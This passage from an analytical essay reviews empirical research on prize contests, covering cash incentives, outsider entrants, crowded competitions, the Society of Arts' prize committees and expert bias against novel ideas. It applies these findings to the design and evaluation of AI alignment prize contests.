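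Commenters described much the same thing when the AI Alignment Prize ended, although that prize already had more than one winner in each round. Vladimir Slepnev's proposal for gradual rewards therefore has some experimental support, at least for a sponsor who plans to run another contest.

The evidence on money is mixed. In a ten-day experiment with more than 500 software developers, Boudreau and Lakhani offered some the chance of a $1,000 prize and others no cash. The money nearly doubled the quality of solutions. At the agricultural shows, medals did more than cash. One of the review's authors speculated that money might matter more in small, unglamorous contests, which would explain the difference. Most alignment contests have been small, though their entrants often cared about the subject already.

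### Outsiders and crowded contests

The usual argument for opening a contest to everyone relies on *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), in which Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had put to more than 12,000 outside scientists. People were more likely to supply a winning solution the further their own field was from the problem's. Women also did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani connect with women's position outside the scientific establishment.

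The scientists chose which problems to attempt, so someone from a distant field probably took part only after noticing that a familiar method might work. The study therefore does not show that a randomly chosen outsider beats a specialist. The companies had also defined their problems well enough for an outsider to understand what they wanted, whereas learning what would count as progress on a conceptual problem may take months. Elliott Thornley, who brought ideas from population ethics to the shutdown problem, is the sort of entrant one would expect from the study's results, though he is not a complete outsider.

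When more people enter a contest, each has a smaller chance of winning and may try less hard. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani measured this in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), using 9,661 software contests. Extra competitors reduced effort but made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptional solution. For the most uncertain problems, the second effect outweighed the first.

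Suppose each of 10 entrants has a 2 per cent chance of an exceptional answer. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the sponsor attracts 50 entrants and the competition halves each person's chance to 1 per cent, the overall chance still rises to 39 per cent. Conceptual problems are among the most uncertain, which favours wide entry, but only if the judges can recognise the exceptional answer among 50. That is easier in a software contest, where a computer can run every entry, than in a contest on a conceptual problem.

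Entrants pay for most of the work. According to Brunt and colleagues, 26 teams spent more than $100 million in total competing for a $10 million prize for a private spacecraft. Rethink Priorities quotes Zorina Khan's finding that competitors in almost all the historical contests she studied invested more than the prize was worth. Much of this money may pay for duplicated work, though sponsors like to count it as money they have attracted.

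### Khan's case against prize committees

*Prestige and Profit* (Khan 2016) examines the Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, which refused to reward patented inventions and required winners to give up any claim to a patent. Inventors who could earn more on the market therefore had a reason not to enter, a problem economists call adverse selection. For example, Samuel Clegg patented a gas meter in 1815, and the Society later gave a gold medal for a minor improvement on it.

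Khan matched a sample of about 2,500 of the Society's awards, made between 1754 and 1850, with patent records. Only 14.8 per cent were for things an inventor could have patented. The Society's gold and silver medals also tended to go to fields in which inventors took out fewer patents in the long run. Khan thinks adverse selection is part of the reason but accepts there could be others.

The committees also chose prize subjects badly. Between 1754 and 1782 the Society offered nearly 6,000 prizes and paid only about a third of them. In 1777 it offered a gold medal for a standard measure of sweetness, and in 1795 it offered prizes for spinning wheels, decades after machines had taken over spinning. Henry Trueman Wood, a later secretary of the Society, complained that judges used idiosyncratic criteria and that some awards may have owed more to sympathy or friendship than to the quality of the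 invention.

Khan's results look very different from those of Brunt and colleagues, but the two societies had different rules. The agricultural society let inventors keep their patents and tested their machines in the field. Both studies measure success largely by patents, so they largely miss useful work that nobody could patent.

Adverse selection of this kind should be milder in a conceptual contest, because nobody can patent a definition of corrigibility and an entrant can usually publish the same essay elsewhere. The closest equivalent to a patent is a well-paid job at a company that keeps its research private. Khan's evidence about committees applies more directly, because a sponsor of a conceptual problem also has to guess which question is worth asking, without a market to correct the guess.

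### How judges treat new ideas

Most contests on conceptual problems ask for something new, and experts seem to mark new ideas down. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) by running a grant competition at a leading research university. They randomly assigned proposals to expert evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own specialty.

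Many novel ideas fail, so a low score for a novel proposal is not necessarily a mistake. Still, a panel that wants originality may have to correct for its own caution, for example by scoring novelty separately, as the ARC Prize does for papers. Experts are also apparently harder, on average, on work in their own area. This is relevant to the AI Alignment Awards, where the two largest shutdown prizes went to work that extended a paper by one of the judges, Nate Soares. But the experiment did not distinguish entries that build on a judge's theory from entries that only share its subject.

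Even a judge with no such bias can miss the best entry, because the chance of a mistake grows with each comparison. Suppose a judge compares eight entries in a knockout with three rounds and has a 75 per cent chance of preferring the better entry each time. The best entry wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.75³, or about 42 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy the figure is about 22 per cent, and with random guessing it is 12.5 per cent. Real panels discuss entries and read them more than once, so they should do better.

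### How a sponsor could measure a conceptual contest

None of these studies measured the effect of a contest on a conceptual problem, and none compared an AI alignment contest with a control group. Burstein and Murray, in a 2016 article quoted by Kudymowa and colleagues, call modern innovation prizes "a scholarly mystery". They say that economic theory, policy writing and statistical research don't explain when a sponsor should prefer a prize, or whether and why prizes work. Much of the theory treats prizes as a replacement for patents, but most sponsors let winners have both.

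Williams recommends field experiments. A sponsor of conceptual contests could run one by listing 20 open questions, offering prizes for ten chosen at random, and counting the papers on each question five years later. Like the agricultural society's rotation, random selection would stop the sponsor from favouring questions that were already attracting interest.

In a small field, counting papers could overstate the effect of prizes, because researchers may switch to prize questions from others. Suppose there are two groups of ten questions, one with prizes and one without, and each would have had 50 papers if no prizes were offered. If the prizes lead researchers to write ten of their papers on prize questions instead of the others, the totals become 60 and 40. The gap is 20 papers, although the prizes have produced no extra papers. The sponsor would have to ask researchers what they had stopped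 working on, and get experts to judge the papers without knowing which questions had carried a prize.

A cheaper experiment would be to choose winners at random from entries just below or just above the standard for a prize. The sponsor could then follow the winners and the losers to see whether winning kept people in the field. This would measure the effect of winning, but not the effect of the contest itself, which might have drawn all of them into the field.
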